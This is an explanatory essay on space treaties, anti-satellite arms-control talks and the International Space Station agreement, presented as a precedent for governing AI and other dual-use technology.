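# International cooperation in space as a precedent for governing AI and other dual-use technology

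## Space law, dual-use technology and what a precedent can show

International cooperation in space consists of the treaties, guidelines and joint projects through which states regulate and share space activity. It began during the Cold War, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, in 1957. Its best-known results are the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and the International Space Station, which the United States and Russia run with European, Japanese and Canadian partners. Governments that distrusted each other negotiated much of this cooperation, and their armed forces also wanted the technology involved. Some people who want international rules for other powerful technologies, such as artificial intelligence (AI), therefore cite space as a precedent, either as evidence that a new arrangement is possible or as a model for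 its design.

### Orbits and speed

An object stays in orbit because it moves sideways fast enough. At 400 kilometres, roughly the height of the space station, gravity is still almost nine-tenths as strong as on the ground, and a satellite that stopped there would drop. A moving satellite also falls, but the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as fast as it falls. The speed needed for a circular orbit is v = √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Earth and r is the distance from the Earth's centre. At 400 kilometres this is about 7.7 kilometres per second, and one orbit takes a little over an hour and a half. The satellite's mass does not appear in the formula, so a loose bolt and a space station at the same height travel at the same speed.

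Low Earth orbit extends to an altitude of about 2,000 kilometres. Cameras there take sharp pictures, crews can reach it quickly, and a satellite passes over many countries in a day whether or not their governments agree. Geostationary orbit lies 35,786 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there moves at about 3.1 kilometres per second and circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to rotate once, so it stays above one spot. This suits television broadcasting, weather observation and early warning of missile launches.

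These speeds make collisions violent. Two objects in low orbit whose paths cross at right angles meet at nearly 11 kilometres per second, and at that speed a one-kilogram fragment carries as much energy as about 14 kilograms of TNT. A deliberate or accidental collision can therefore destroy a satellite without any explosive. But a spacecraft that matches another's orbit can approach it at walking pace. Crews dock with a station this way, and a craft sent to repair or sabotage a satellite would reach it the same way.

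### Dual-use technology

A technology is dual use when it has both civilian and military applications. A rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead to another continent. American intelligence analysts reported in 1962 that the Soviet space programme and missile force shared boosters and launch sites. A camera satellite can photograph airfields as well as wheat fields. A robotic arm that can grip a broken satellite to repair it can also grip a working one and break off its antenna.

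Almost every technology is dual use to some degree, so negotiators learn little from the label alone. They learn more from two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship, with its heavy guns and armour, looks nothing like a freighter, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspection would reveal. An inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one in a drone factory may learn how the country builds all its drones, which would help a rival choose targets or copy designs.

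Limits are hardest to agree when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike and the technology is widely used. States need inspectors to catch cheating because the versions look alike, but they have the most to lose by letting inspectors in because the technology is so widespread. Past agreements mostly fit this account. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped warships without any inspections, because foreign intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty brought inspectors into civilian nuclear plants, which governments could tolerate because the plants revealed little else. States have agreed no comparable limits on drones or cyber weapons, which are hard to tell from civilian equivalents and are used across whole economies. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention fits less well, because it bans a technology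 of this kind but has no inspection system. Politics and military advantage also matter, so the pattern is only a tendency. The two properties can also change over time. Early satellites were few and easy to identify, but by the 1980s armies, shipping companies and surveyors all depended on them.

### The five treaties and their committee

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) drafted all five United Nations space treaties, according to Secure World Foundation's *International Governance of Space Activities*. The dates in the table come from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), which supports the committee. The numbers of parties are as of 1 January 2025 and come from COPUOS's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025).

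| Treaty | Date | Parties | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | 116 | Bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and national claims to territory in space |
| Rescue Agreement | 1968 | 100 | Obliges states to help astronauts in distress and return them |
| Liability Convention | 1972 | 100 | Makes launching states liable for damage that their space objects cause |
| Registration Convention | 1975 | 76 | Obliges states to register the objects they launch with the UN |
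| Moon Agreement | 1979 | 17 | Declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of humankind |

The United Nations' *International Space Law Explained* dates the last two treaties to 1976 and 1984, when they took effect. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the launch territory or facility, so several states may be liable for one satellite.

The General Assembly created COPUOS as a temporary committee in 1958 and made it permanent the following year, with 24 members. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) reports that by July 2026 it had 110 members and 62 permanent observers. The committee decides everything by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. At its June 2026 session, members argued over whether documents should keep using the term "developing countries", which the United States had rejected. They failed to adopt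 the session's report, which left COPUOS without an agreed agenda for 2027. Martinez thinks the larger membership gives the committee more legitimacy but also forces it to weaken its agreements. Anyone who holds up COPUOS as a model should bear in mind that it was much smaller when it produced the treaties.

### Treaty and soft law

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and resolutions that states endorse but are not legally obliged to follow. COPUOS has produced no treaty since the Moon Agreement and has worked through soft law instead, including 2007 guidelines on limiting debris and 2019 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities.

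Soft law and binding law are less distinct than they sound. The General Assembly's 1963 declaration of principles for space was soft law, and the Outer Space Treaty grew out of it four years later. Technical guidelines can also become binding country by country, once states write them into national law, as Rosanna Hoffmann, a legal officer at UNOOSA, explains in the United Nations guide. For example, Malaysia's delegation told the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee in April 2026 that a national space law, in full force since January 2025, keeps Malaysian activities in line with the UN guidelines on debris and sustainability. The statement appears in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Outer Space*.

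The guidelines may work less well where no national law backs them. For *Governing Outer Space*, Sandler (2025) interviewed officials from several national space agencies, who said that they apply the 2019 guidelines after weighing costs against benefits. Sandler is arguing for a new standing conference of the Outer Space Treaty's parties and so has some interest in a pessimistic finding, but the officials' admission is credible because they have little reason to understate their own compliance.

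Binding treaties do not guarantee results either. Under the Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft, whether or not it was careless. For a collision in orbit, the victim must prove fault, and Sandler points out that states have never agreed on what counts as careful behaviour in orbit, which makes fault almost impossible to prove. The Moon Agreement binds the states that joined it, but no major spacefaring power has joined.

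International law can also come from custom, which becomes binding when states follow a practice consistently and believe that the law requires it. Custom has produced few rules for space that everyone accepts. Since 2015, American law has let private companies own the resources they extract in space. Luxembourg followed in 2017, but other governments still dispute that such laws are compatible with the Outer Space Treaty.

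New treaties look unlikely for now. The US delegation said at the same April 2026 meeting that the existing legal framework works and needs no further binding agreements, though it was willing to discuss non-binding principles and guidance. Because COPUOS decides by consensus, that position is enough to limit it to soft law.

### National technical means

Parties to a weapons agreement need some way to know whether the others are complying. One way is through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other sensors. These let a state check compliance without sending inspectors across a border or requiring the observed state to hand anything over.

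The arrangement still depends on a kind of cooperation. In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against each other's missiles. Under Article XII, each side would check compliance using its own technical means, consistently with international law. Each also agreed not to interfere with the other's technical means or deliberately conceal things to defeat them, although the ban on concealment did not require changes to existing construction practices. In effect, the two adversaries agreed to leave each other's spy satellites alone because each needed its own. SALT II, the 1979 agreement on long-range missiles and bombers, also relied largely on these methods, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*.

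Satellites can count only what is visible from above. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026) notes that they monitor missile silos, submarines and heavy bombers well, but that the ability to track deployed warheads deteriorates without people on the ground. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, therefore also relied on up to 18 on-site inspections a year by each side and an exchange of about 2,000 notifications a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

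New START expired in February 2026, and its ban on interfering with national technical means lapsed with it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if something now blinds an early-warning satellite, analysts could suspect that an attack is under way. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an interim agreement in which both sides would deliberately expose their weapons to satellite view. That could preserve the limits on launchers fairly well, but it would do less for the limits on warheads, for the reason the European Leadership Network gives.

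### Three uses of a precedent

People may cite a precedent to prove that cooperation is possible, to supply a design for it, or to show what causes it. A case that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

A precedent can most easily show that something is possible, because one case is enough. New START's inspections, for example, disprove the claim that nuclear rivals will never admit each other's officials to their missile bases. But the case must involve the obstacle that the sceptic has in mind, and the parties must have given up something they wanted. A ban on a weapon that nobody planned to build would prove very little. Even a good case shows only that the probability of cooperation is above zero, which could still mean two per cent.

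A governance design can work for a new technology only if that technology shares the features that made the design work before. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, applies this test to nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Nuclear controls concentrate on things inspectors can find and count, above all the material for bombs. The end products of AI development are software and model weights (the numbers a system learns in training), which anyone can copy. Vermeer concludes that a nuclear-style regime might suit AI that poses grave risks, takes great resources to build and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor. For AI without those features, the better comparison may be encryption, where American export controls failed to stop the spread of the algorithms.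 The same test applies to space arrangements. A promise not to interfere with satellites helps to verify a limit on missile silos because silos are visible from orbit, but it would not help to verify a limit on something kept indoors.

Claims about what made an agreement possible need to be tested by comparing cases. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted inspectors at both missile bases and space-launch sites, since the two looked so similar. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in buried silos while space rockets still stood on open pads, and the two governments agreed to limit missiles without requiring inspectors. The change in appearance probably helped, but over the same years reconnaissance satellites improved and the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in strategic forces. One case cannot separate these explanations.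 Talks on anti-satellite weapons stalled in 1979, the year the same two governments signed SALT II, so the state of their relations can hardly explain by itself why some talks succeeded and others failed. The space station poses a similar but harder problem, since a joint project may improve relations between rivals or may merely follow an improvement that has already happened.

All three uses suffer from selection bias because people remember the successes. Suppose states attempt twenty agreements and four succeed. A historian who studies only those four may find patient negotiators in every one and recommend patience. If a study of the sixteen failures would show equally patient negotiators, the evidence doesn't support that advice. Some failures leave hardly any trace, since governments seldom open talks they expect to fail. Vermeer acknowledges a related problem, which is that the four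 technologies were chosen mainly because influential people already propose them as models for AI. The study does include governance failures, such as the 2018 birth of the first children with edited genomes. Sceptics can also be selective by citing only the talks that collapsed.

Judgments of the record also depend on when they are made. New START looked like a lasting success in 2019 but has since ended without a replacement. A fair account of space cooperation has to include the Moon Agreement, with its 17 parties, and the abandoned talks on anti-satellite weapons alongside the Outer Space Treaty and the International Space Station. It also has to distinguish the parts of the record that apply to other dual-use technology from those that depended on conditions specific to space.

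## The Outer Space Treaty and the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Over the next two decades they discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons, meaning any system designed to damage, disable or interfere with a satellite, but reached no agreement. Since the rivals and the setting were the same both times, comparing the two cases can help explain what made cooperation in space possible.

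### Ten years of negotiation

Western governments sought rules for space before anything had reached orbit. Early in 1957 the United States proposed international verification of tests of space objects, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch Sputnik, refused. In 1960 President Eisenhower suggested extending the principles of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which barred military activity in Antarctica, to space. The Soviet Union would agree to restrict space to peaceful uses only if the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles. Western governments declined because they thought this would upset the military balance.

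Moscow dropped the condition in 1963, after the two governments and Britain had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) gives much of the credit for settling the remaining question, inspections, to the American official Raymond Garthoff, who told the Soviets that Washington would not insist on them. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko quickly proposed a ban in public. On 17 October the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1884, which called on all states to keep nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. In December it adopted the declaration of principles that later became the basis for the Outer Space Treaty.

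Neither resolution was binding. According to the historian Stephen Buono's *The Province of All Mankind*, when the Soviet probe Luna 9 landed softly on the Moon in early 1966, American officials feared that astronauts might arrive before a binding rule against claiming territory there. President Johnson proposed a treaty in May, and the American and Soviet governments both submitted drafts on 16 June. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, later recalled that the two sides agreed on about 80 per cent from the start. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The United States accepted the wider scope because it did not interfere with any American plans.

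Two disputes then held up the talks. The Americans wanted access at all times to other countries' bases on the Moon, but the Soviets would allow visits only if they were reciprocal. The Soviets also wanted any country that let one state build a satellite-tracking station to offer the same terms to every other party. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which all had tracking agreements with the United States, objected. The Americans eventually accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice, and the Soviets dropped their demand for equal access to tracking stations.

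Both governments got what they wanted and gave up little. Washington headed off territorial claims on the Moon, kept its spy satellites free of restrictions and showed that the superpowers could still cooperate during the Vietnam War. Moscow kept inspectors away from its rockets. Other states had some influence, though less. Brazil successfully pressed to move the promise that exploration would benefit all countries from the preamble into Article I, where it would have legal effect. India's delegation called it "disastrous" that the ban left out conventional weapons, but the superpowers did not add them.

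The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0 in April 1967, and it took effect on 10 October.

### What the articles require

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty (United Nations, 2002) rules out national appropriation of space or celestial bodies, whether by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation" or in any other way. The article does not define appropriation, so governments still argue over mining. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for lunar exploration that the United States launched in 2020, treat extracting resources as compatible with Article II. They also provide for "safety zones" around lunar operations. Sandler reports that 59 countries have signed the accords, and that Russia and China regard the zones as a form of appropriation.

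Article IV bars states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. On the Moon and other celestial bodies, it also bans military bases, tests of any kind of weapon and military manoeuvres. States may still put conventional weapons and spy satellites in orbit, develop weapons to attack satellites, and build nuclear missiles that would cross space on the way to their targets. Nor did Article IV prohibit the Soviet Union from test-firing an aircraft cannon from its Salyut 3 space station in the mid-1970s, a test the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) recall in *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves*.

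Governments had to interpret Article IV within a month of the treaty taking effect. In November 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union had been testing a fractional orbital bombardment system. This was a large missile that would send a warhead part of the way around the Earth and then fire a braking rocket to bring it down. The warhead could approach the United States from the south, while the early-warning radars faced north. McNamara argued that the tests were lawful because the vehicles carried no warheads and came down before completing an orbit, and because Article IV does not prohibit development.

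State Department officials objected that nothing in the treaty limits it to full orbits, but the administration overruled them. Taunton Paine traced the dispute through government archives in *Bombs in orbit?* (The Space Review, 2018). He concludes that the administration read the treaty leniently more because it needed Soviet help with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than because of the Outer Space Treaty's wording. In practice, the ban came to cover weapons stationed in space but not weapons that pass through it.

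Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, including those of companies and other non-governmental bodies. They must authorise private missions and supervise them continuously. But the parties have never agreed what counts as adequate supervision, so each country decides how strict to be. Article VII makes launching states liable for damage.

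Under Article VIII, a state keeps jurisdiction and control over every space object it has registered. Owners also keep their rights to an object and its component parts while it is in space. Another country therefore cannot collect a satellite without permission, even if it stopped working decades ago.

Article IX obliges states to act with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties. A state that has reason to believe its plans could cause potentially harmful interference with others' peaceful activities must consult them before going ahead. A state that fears interference from someone else may request consultation. The duty to consult is weak because the state planning the activity judges for itself whether it applies. Nobody else can forbid the activity, and the treaty creates no court or regular meeting of the parties that could settle what "harmful" means.

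### A ban without inspectors

Article XII lets parties visit each other's stations and vehicles on the Moon. The treaty has no equivalent provision for orbit, where a bomb would be most useful.

American officials considered inspecting payloads before launch but decided against it for several reasons. If Washington demanded to inspect Soviet launches, Moscow could demand to inspect launches of American spy satellites. Paine found that American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. Officials also saw little reason for anyone to cheat. A missile on the ground was a cheaper and more effective way to deliver a warhead than a bomb in orbit, and a bomb meant to frighten people would be of little use if no one knew about it.

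American officials were less sure that they could detect violations. A memo of February 1967 reported that the United States could detect launches and satellites in low orbits, but that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned the previous autumn that the country could not verify whether weapons of mass destruction were in orbit. Officials considered sending astronauts to inspect satellites, but NASA pointed out that the satellites might be booby-trapped.

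The administration answered that a few hidden bombs would not change the balance, because both sides already had large missile forces. A useful orbital force would need many weapons and a large supporting programme, which would be very hard to hide. The United States therefore only had to notice a big deployment early enough to respond, which is much easier than knowing what was inside each satellite. This standard only works for weapons that make little difference in small numbers.

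### The theory of detection and disclosure

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer a general explanation of why states can limit some dual-use technologies and not others. Their work is the source of the two properties introduced earlier, distinguishability and integration. They judge distinguishability by the technology's physical features, how much military and civilian development overlap, where states deploy each version, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. They judge integration by how many uses the technology has and how cheaply people can adopt it. They call a technology with few uses "niche".

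A state needs a certain amount of monitoring to trust an agreement, but it will accept only a limited amount because it has secrets to protect. A deal is possible only if the amount needed is smaller than the amount accepted. States need more monitoring when a technology's civilian and military versions look alike, and they accept less when the technology is widely used. When both are true, there may be no workable level of monitoring, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

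They tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, from machine guns to satellites. Some technologies changed over time and count more than once, for a total of 29 episodes.

| Combination | Episodes | Expected obstacle | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable and niche | 2 | Little | Outer Space Treaty; limits on long-range missiles from the 1970s |
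| Indistinguishable and niche | 6 | Cheating is hard to detect, but inspections are tolerable | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early long-range rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
| Distinguishable and integrated | 16 | Inspections reveal too much, but states need fewer of them | Many limits on conventional arms, which states checked through intelligence or restricted inspections |
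| Indistinguishable and integrated | 5 | Cheating is hard to detect and inspections reveal too much | No limits on cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles or space technology after 1970; one unverified ban, on biological weapons |

The data set covers a whole population of cases, including failures, which partly addresses concerns about selection bias. Vaynman and Volpe also left out components such as semiconductors. Nobody has seriously tried to limit those through arms control, so including them would have added cases that easily confirmed their theory.

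Caution is still warranted because Vaynman and Volpe drew up the list and scored the technologies themselves. Only two episodes fall in the most favourable group, and the same two superpowers dominate both. Vaynman and Volpe also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because nobody can verify it. That seems generous, since the theory predicts that agreements in the dead zone will fail, and states signing one should count at least somewhat against it.

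### How satellites changed after 1970

In the 1960s outsiders could often tell what a satellite was for. Many spy satellites flew over the poles, because the Earth turns beneath such an orbit and the camera passes over a new strip of territory each time. The United States launched its spy satellites from California, while many of NASA's more visible missions left from Florida. An American intelligence analyst wrote in 1969 that, more often than not, anyone who knew the signs could identify a Soviet spacecraft's type from public information. Satellites also did only a few jobs and were expensive. Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, cost $850 million in 1960 dollars.

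Vaynman and Volpe therefore class early space technology as distinguishable and niche, and see the 1967 treaty as the expected result. Paine's documents complicate this explanation, since officials admitted that they might never identify a disguised bomb. Secrecy was also already a problem if Washington would rather lose the treaty than open its satellites. The explanation still holds in a narrower form, because a bombing programme large enough to be useful would have stood out from civilian activity, even though a single bomb might not have.

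Both properties changed during the 1970s. Crews began living on space stations, and spacecraft routinely manoeuvred close to one another and docked, using skills that sabotage also requires. In 1982 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union's planned Mir station would provide civilian cover for military research, including research on anti-satellite weapons. Ordinary military forces came to use satellites for navigation, targeting and communications, and civilian use also spread. An inspector looking for a hidden weapon could now learn a good deal about how a country fought and traded.

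### Three attempts to restrict anti-satellite weapons

President Carter's administration opened talks in 1978 to seek a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Its officials knew that verification would be extremely difficult because so many systems built for other purposes could also attack a satellite. The main example was the Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans considered it plainly civilian, but the Soviets frequently asked for it to go on the list of banned weapons, and some Soviet analysts even feared that it might drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow. The Americans said they would not use the Shuttle against satellites in any way, but they struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to check. The Americans also suspected the Soviets of hiding weapons on satellites. The talks stalled in 1979.

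Vaynman and Volpe count 1981–82 as a second failure, though the exchanges in their case study fell short of negotiations. The Soviet Union made proposals, including draft treaties at the UN to ban placing any kind of weapon in orbit, and the United States rejected them. Secretary of State George Shultz cited verification problems.

In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban because some systems developed for other missions can attack satellites. A country that regularly practised docking, as the Soviet Union did, could use this as cover to develop a craft that would detonate beside another country's satellite. Inspections might help, but the Soviets could then demand access to any American system that they claimed was a weapon. The administration considered this an unacceptable risk to secret information and also warned of harm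 to civilian uses of space.

The report matches the theory almost point by point, which makes it Vaynman and Volpe's best documentary evidence. But it is also a government's public defence of a position it had already taken. Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences partly based in space, the year before the report, and the United States successfully tested an anti-satellite weapon the year after. An administration with those plans had reason to stress the difficulty of verification whether or not it was the real obstacle.

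The two governments agreed at Geneva in 1985 to hold talks on space alongside talks on missiles. In renewed talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1987–89, American officials stressed the importance of on-site inspections but would not accept the security risks. The two sides again reached no agreement on space, although in the same years they were working out detailed inspections for missiles, which went into treaties signed in 1987 and 1991.

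### Rival explanations

The first talks stalled in 1979, the year SALT II was signed, and before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December ended the period of easier relations known as détente. The end of détente, which some historians blame for the failures, therefore doesn't explain the first one well. Poor relations could explain the failure in the early 1980s as easily as dual-use technology does, so that episode is weak evidence for either explanation. The talks of 1987–89 are the best evidence that dual-use technology was the obstacle, because they failed while relations were improving and missile negotiators were succeeding.

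A harder objection is that the superpowers gave up nothing in 1967. The *Chicago Tribune* scoffed that there was nothing to gain from a military base on the Moon, and Buono reports that this was the most common criticism of the treaty. Orbital bombs were inferior to missiles, whereas anti-satellite weapons were useful and became more so as armies came to depend on satellites. A small hidden stock of anti-satellite weapons could also do real damage, which was not true of a few orbital bombs. The 1967 treaty and the later talks therefore differed in both the technology involved and the military value of what governments were being asked to give up.

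India's complaint in 1966 helps separate the effect of military interest from that of verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe score space technology at that time as distinguishable and niche, so a ban on conventional weapons in orbit should have faced few technical obstacles, but the superpowers still refused to include one. At the Senate hearings on the treaty, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called for more research on anti-satellite weapons. This suggests that military interest was enough to block a wider ban before verification became so difficult.

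The dividing line at 1970 is also inexact. Vaynman and Volpe list the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which banned space-based systems and limited those on the ground, among the agreements of the earlier period.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains why talks failed even when both governments were willing to negotiate better than it explains why the 1967 treaty succeeded. The low value of orbital bombs probably mattered at least as much as technology to the treaty's success, and Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology has a separate effect, all else being equal. For technologies in the dead zone, where they expect military AI to fall, they suggest managing what states do rather than what they possess. For example, a rule against attacking satellites does not require anyone to decide whether the Space Shuttle is a weapon, but other states learn of a violation only after the damage is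 done.

### Whether the treaty still works

Barentine and Venkatesan argue that the space institutions created during the Cold War no longer do what their founders intended. The Outer Space Treaty has no real means of enforcement and no definite way to resolve disputes. It relies on goodwill, which they think is running out as governments prepare for war in space and leave more to private companies. The United States made more than half of launches to low Earth orbit in 2025, and in their view it is retreating from its duty under Article VI to supervise its companies. They compare the treaty to the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the Second World War. They want the law to recognise space as an environment, and governments to consider environmental harm before they license a mission.

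Their account of the treaty's weaknesses is persuasive, but some of their history is not. They write that developing countries were wholly shut out of the negotiations, but Buono's account of Brazil's role contradicts this. They suggest that major powers may already have nuclear weapons in space, though they call this "speculative at best", and cite an American test in 1962 as an earlier example. That test, five years before the treaty, exploded a warhead carried up by a rocket and stationed nothing in orbit. They acknowledge that they are not scholars of war or international relations.

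They do not want to scrap the treaty, which they call the best option to date. Others are more positive. Johnson (2017), in *2017 and the Fiftieth Anniversary of the Outer Space Treaty*, points out that armies, companies and universities all operate in space under the treaty's binding rules. Sandler, who criticises its undefined terms at length, still calls the treaty system the only rules that spacefaring nations "universally and consistently observe". This is weaker praise than it sounds, because rules with undefined terms are easier to observe. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is clearer than most of the treaty. Even Russia, which vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban in 2024, denied any plan to break it, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Vetoes U.N. Security Council Resolution on Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2024).

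An essay in The Space Review defends the vagueness as deliberate, since governments sign more readily when the wording leaves room for their interests to change. The bombardment tests of 1967 support this argument, because a strict reading would have put the Soviet Union in open breach within weeks, at a time when Washington needed its help on nuclear proliferation. But flexible wording works best when someone can update it, and the treaty's drafters provided no body to do so. Sandler attributes this partly to timing, because treaties with regular conferences of their parties became common only in the 1970s. The parties can amend the text, but an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Any party may leave on a year's notice, yet membership is still growing and has reached 118 by Barentine and Venkatesan's count.

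## How the International Space Station agreement divides ownership, control and cost

The Outer Space Treaty mainly restricts what states may do. To build the International Space Station, governments also had to agree on who would own each part, who would give the orders and who would pay. They did this in the 1998 Intergovernmental Agreement on the International Space Station (the station agreement), whose full text is a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). The station agreement replaced a 1988 agreement that the original partners made before inviting Russia to join. The 15 states that signed it form five partners: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of 11 European states that act together through the European Space Agency (ESA).

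### Three tiers with NASA at the centre

The station agreement, which binds governments, is the top of three tiers. Below it are four memoranda of understanding, in which NASA settles the details with ESA, the Russian and Canadian space agencies and the government of Japan. The bottom tier consists of implementing arrangements for particular jobs and exchanges. Each tier must comply with the one above it.

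In an early phase of the station project, which began in 1985, the partners relied only on memoranda between their space agencies. Ferrazzani and Farand, who both worked for ESA and witnessed the negotiations, give three reasons for involving governments in the next phase in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement*. The station would cost each partner billions, it would last for decades, and space agencies have no power over matters such as jurisdiction, liability and immigration.

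NASA is a party to all four memoranda, while every other agency is a party to only one. If ESA has an obligation to Japan, it makes the commitment to NASA, which makes a matching commitment to Japan. These two-party documents even created the committees on which all the agencies sit. The United States at first wanted the same pattern for the agreements between governments. Its delegation travelled from capital to capital, asking each government to accept changes the delegation had just negotiated with another. The other partners found this impractical, and in late 1987 the United States accepted a single agreement among all the governments.

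Ratification was slow. The 1988 agreement only ever took effect for the United States and Japan. The 1998 agreement took effect on 27 March 2001, but not for Europe until early 2007 (Aoki, 2014, *Analysis of the Legal Instruments Operating the ISS*). Under a one-page interim arrangement, signatories promised to carry out the agreement as far as their own laws allowed until they had ratified it. For constitutional reasons, several European states could not sign even this arrangement.

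Europe therefore did almost all its work on the station under the interim arrangement. The memorandum between NASA and ESA took effect in January 2008, days before the launch of Columbus, the European laboratory. Governments were evidently willing to spend heavily before their treaty obligations took effect. But Europe was relying mainly on the United States, an old ally, so this may be weak evidence of what rivals would accept.

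### Different laws in different modules

The partners first had to decide whether the station was legally one object or several. *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* (Zhukov, 1999) explains that if the station were a single object, one state would register it and the modules would be its component parts. The United States was ready to claim jurisdiction over the whole station. Other proposals included joint registration and registration by an international organisation. After months of discussion, the partners chose separate registration.

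Under Article 5, each partner registers the modules it provides and keeps jurisdiction and control over them, as Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty allows. This holds no matter who launched the module, so the first one counts as American because NASA provided it, even though it went up on a Russian rocket.

Article 5 also gives each partner jurisdiction over its own nationals anywhere on the station. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't distinguish between crew members by nationality. Negotiators added the Article 5 clause at the last minute, and Ferrazzani and Farand criticise it. Russia has flown paying visitors from the United States and from countries outside the partnership, and its legal authority over them is unclear.

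The Columbus laboratory is the most complicated case because ESA, which registers it, is not a state and has no criminal or patent law of its own. Zhukov therefore counted 11 national jurisdictions over the laboratory. How far each country's law applies there depends on what its parliament has done. France and Germany wrote the whole agreement into national law, while the United Kingdom took no particular steps. In practice, ESA supervises the European astronauts, who are its employees.

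Under Article 6, each partner owns what it supplies, although the European states entrust ownership of their share to ESA and Japan names an entity to own its share. A partner must notify the others before transferring a module and needs their agreement to transfer it to anyone outside the partnership. Users keep ownership of equipment they bring aboard. Owning a laboratory does not give a partner ownership of the data or materials that others produce there.

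Under Article 21, the intellectual property law that applies to an invention depends on where in the station it was made. If a Canadian astronaut invents something in the Japanese laboratory, the law treats the invention as made in Japan. Any European partner state may treat work in Columbus, the European laboratory, as done on its own territory, so the article prevents an owner from recovering damages in two European countries for the same infringement. It also makes a licence that is valid in one of those countries valid in all of them. These rules may matter less than they seem to. Farand (1999), in *Legal Environment for the Exploitation of the International Space Station (ISS)*, expected researchers to make most inventions on the ground, after their samples and data had returned to Earth.

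Criminal jurisdiction depends on the suspect's nationality instead. Under Article 22, if a Canadian astronaut damaged the Japanese laboratory, Canada would have the first right to prosecute. Japan could ask for consultations, and could then prosecute if, within 90 days, Canada either agreed or failed to assure Japan that it would refer the case to Canadian prosecutors. The 1988 agreement had also let states claim jurisdiction based on where the offence happened. Aoki thinks nationality alone may suit projects whose members know little of each other's legal systems. Zhukov thought the problem was unlikely to arise, because space medicine had become good at choosing compatible crews.

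### Who decides when consensus fails

Article 7 makes consensus the goal in every management committee. It also gives the United States, through NASA, responsibility for overall coordination, engineering and safety. The other partners manage their own programmes. They can also decide design questions that affect only their own modules, unless agreed documents already cover those questions.

NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) sets out what happens when the station's partners disagree. The Multilateral Coordination Board, the top committee for operating the station, includes all five agencies and has a NASA chair. If the board cannot agree in time, the chair may decide, but cannot take away rights that the memorandum specifically grants. A partner that objects can start consultations, and until these end it need not apply the decision to its own modules. If the disagreement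 is mainly political, the chair cannot decide, and the partners can only consult.

A similar rule governed construction. ESA could appeal against a decision by the NASA-chaired control board and wait for the outcome before carrying it out on its own modules, but NASA could meanwhile carry it out on American ones. NASA has the most authority when delay could endanger the crew. In an emergency in orbit that leaves no time for consultation, it decides alone, using procedures that the partners agreed in advance. By contrast, the panel that assigns crews has a rotating chair and decides only by consensus.

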